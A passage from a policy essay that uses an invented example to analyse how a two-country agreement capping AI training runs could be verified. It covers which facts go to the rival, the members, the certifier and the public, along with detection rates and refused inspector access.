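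An AI agreement would be simpler to start with two countries than with everyone. The IAEA has to treat about 180 states with comprehensive agreements in a broadly similar way, while a first AI agreement could be tailored to two programs and a few dozen large data centres. But nobody has worked out the details. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, do not explain how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

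### Five facts about an invented program

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. One country has six large data centres with 240,000 chips similar to H100s, and its largest run of the year took 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, just under the limit. Its rival has also signed and wants to know whether it is keeping its word. The facts could go to different readers:

| Fact | Who gets the detail | What others get |
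|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | The rival | Other members and the public get the number of sites |
| Chip count | All members | The public gets a rounded figure, and only the certifier has the count for each site |
| Largest training run | The public | Nothing is held back |
| Model design | The certifier's sealed machine | Members learn whether it matched the declaration |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The certifier | Members get "pass" or "fail" for each danger, and the public learns whether the tests took place |

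A rival can probably find six large data centres by satellite anyway, so giving it a list of them gives away little. With the list, it can concentrate on looking for a seventh. The size of the largest training run is a single number that reveals little about how the company trained the model. Detailed test results should stay with the certifier because they could show which attacks the model is good at helping with.

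The rival can now work out that 240,000 chips, at ordinary training speed, can do about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations in a year. The largest declared run used only 3% of that. From the five facts alone, the rival can't tell whether the other 97% went to customers and experiments or to a forbidden run.

Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from the certifier's statement that the chips did nothing else forbidden. If the certifier relied on electricity meters that performed as well as the best result Kimpson and colleagues found, it could still miss about 4.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, more than four times the limit. The rival would want to know that before it relaxed. It should also treat a "pass" on the dangerous-capability tests only as evidence that the testers didn't find a problem.

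Now suppose the certifier also reports its detection rates, using the earlier figures of 90% for declared sites and 30% for hidden ones. A clean report still lowers a 10% suspicion only to about 7.6%, but the rival now knows to use its own satellites and spies to look for hidden sites. If they would find half of the hidden sites that the certifier missed, and they find nothing, the rival's suspicion falls to about 4%. Without the two rates, the rival might have wasted that effort on the six sites that the certifier was already watching well.

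If the certifier published a detection rate of 30%, a cheat could also infer that it should build a hidden site, though it could work that out from published research. A harder problem is that nobody knows the real rate for hidden AI sites or hidden nuclear plants. The certifier could estimate it by having a cooperative country hide a few test sites and counting how many the certifier's inspectors found.

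Reports of refused access can be just as useful if they include numbers. Suppose the country kept inspectors out of a hall with 40,000 chips for three weeks. Even at full speed, those chips could do only about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations in that time, so they couldn't have completed a forbidden run on their own. The rival might complain, but it wouldn't need to be alarmed. If the refusal had lasted three months, the chips could have passed the limit at ordinary training speed, and the rival would have good reason to demand an explanation. The neighbours of the three states that restricted IAEA access in 2019 couldn't make this kind of estimate, because the agency didn't name the states.
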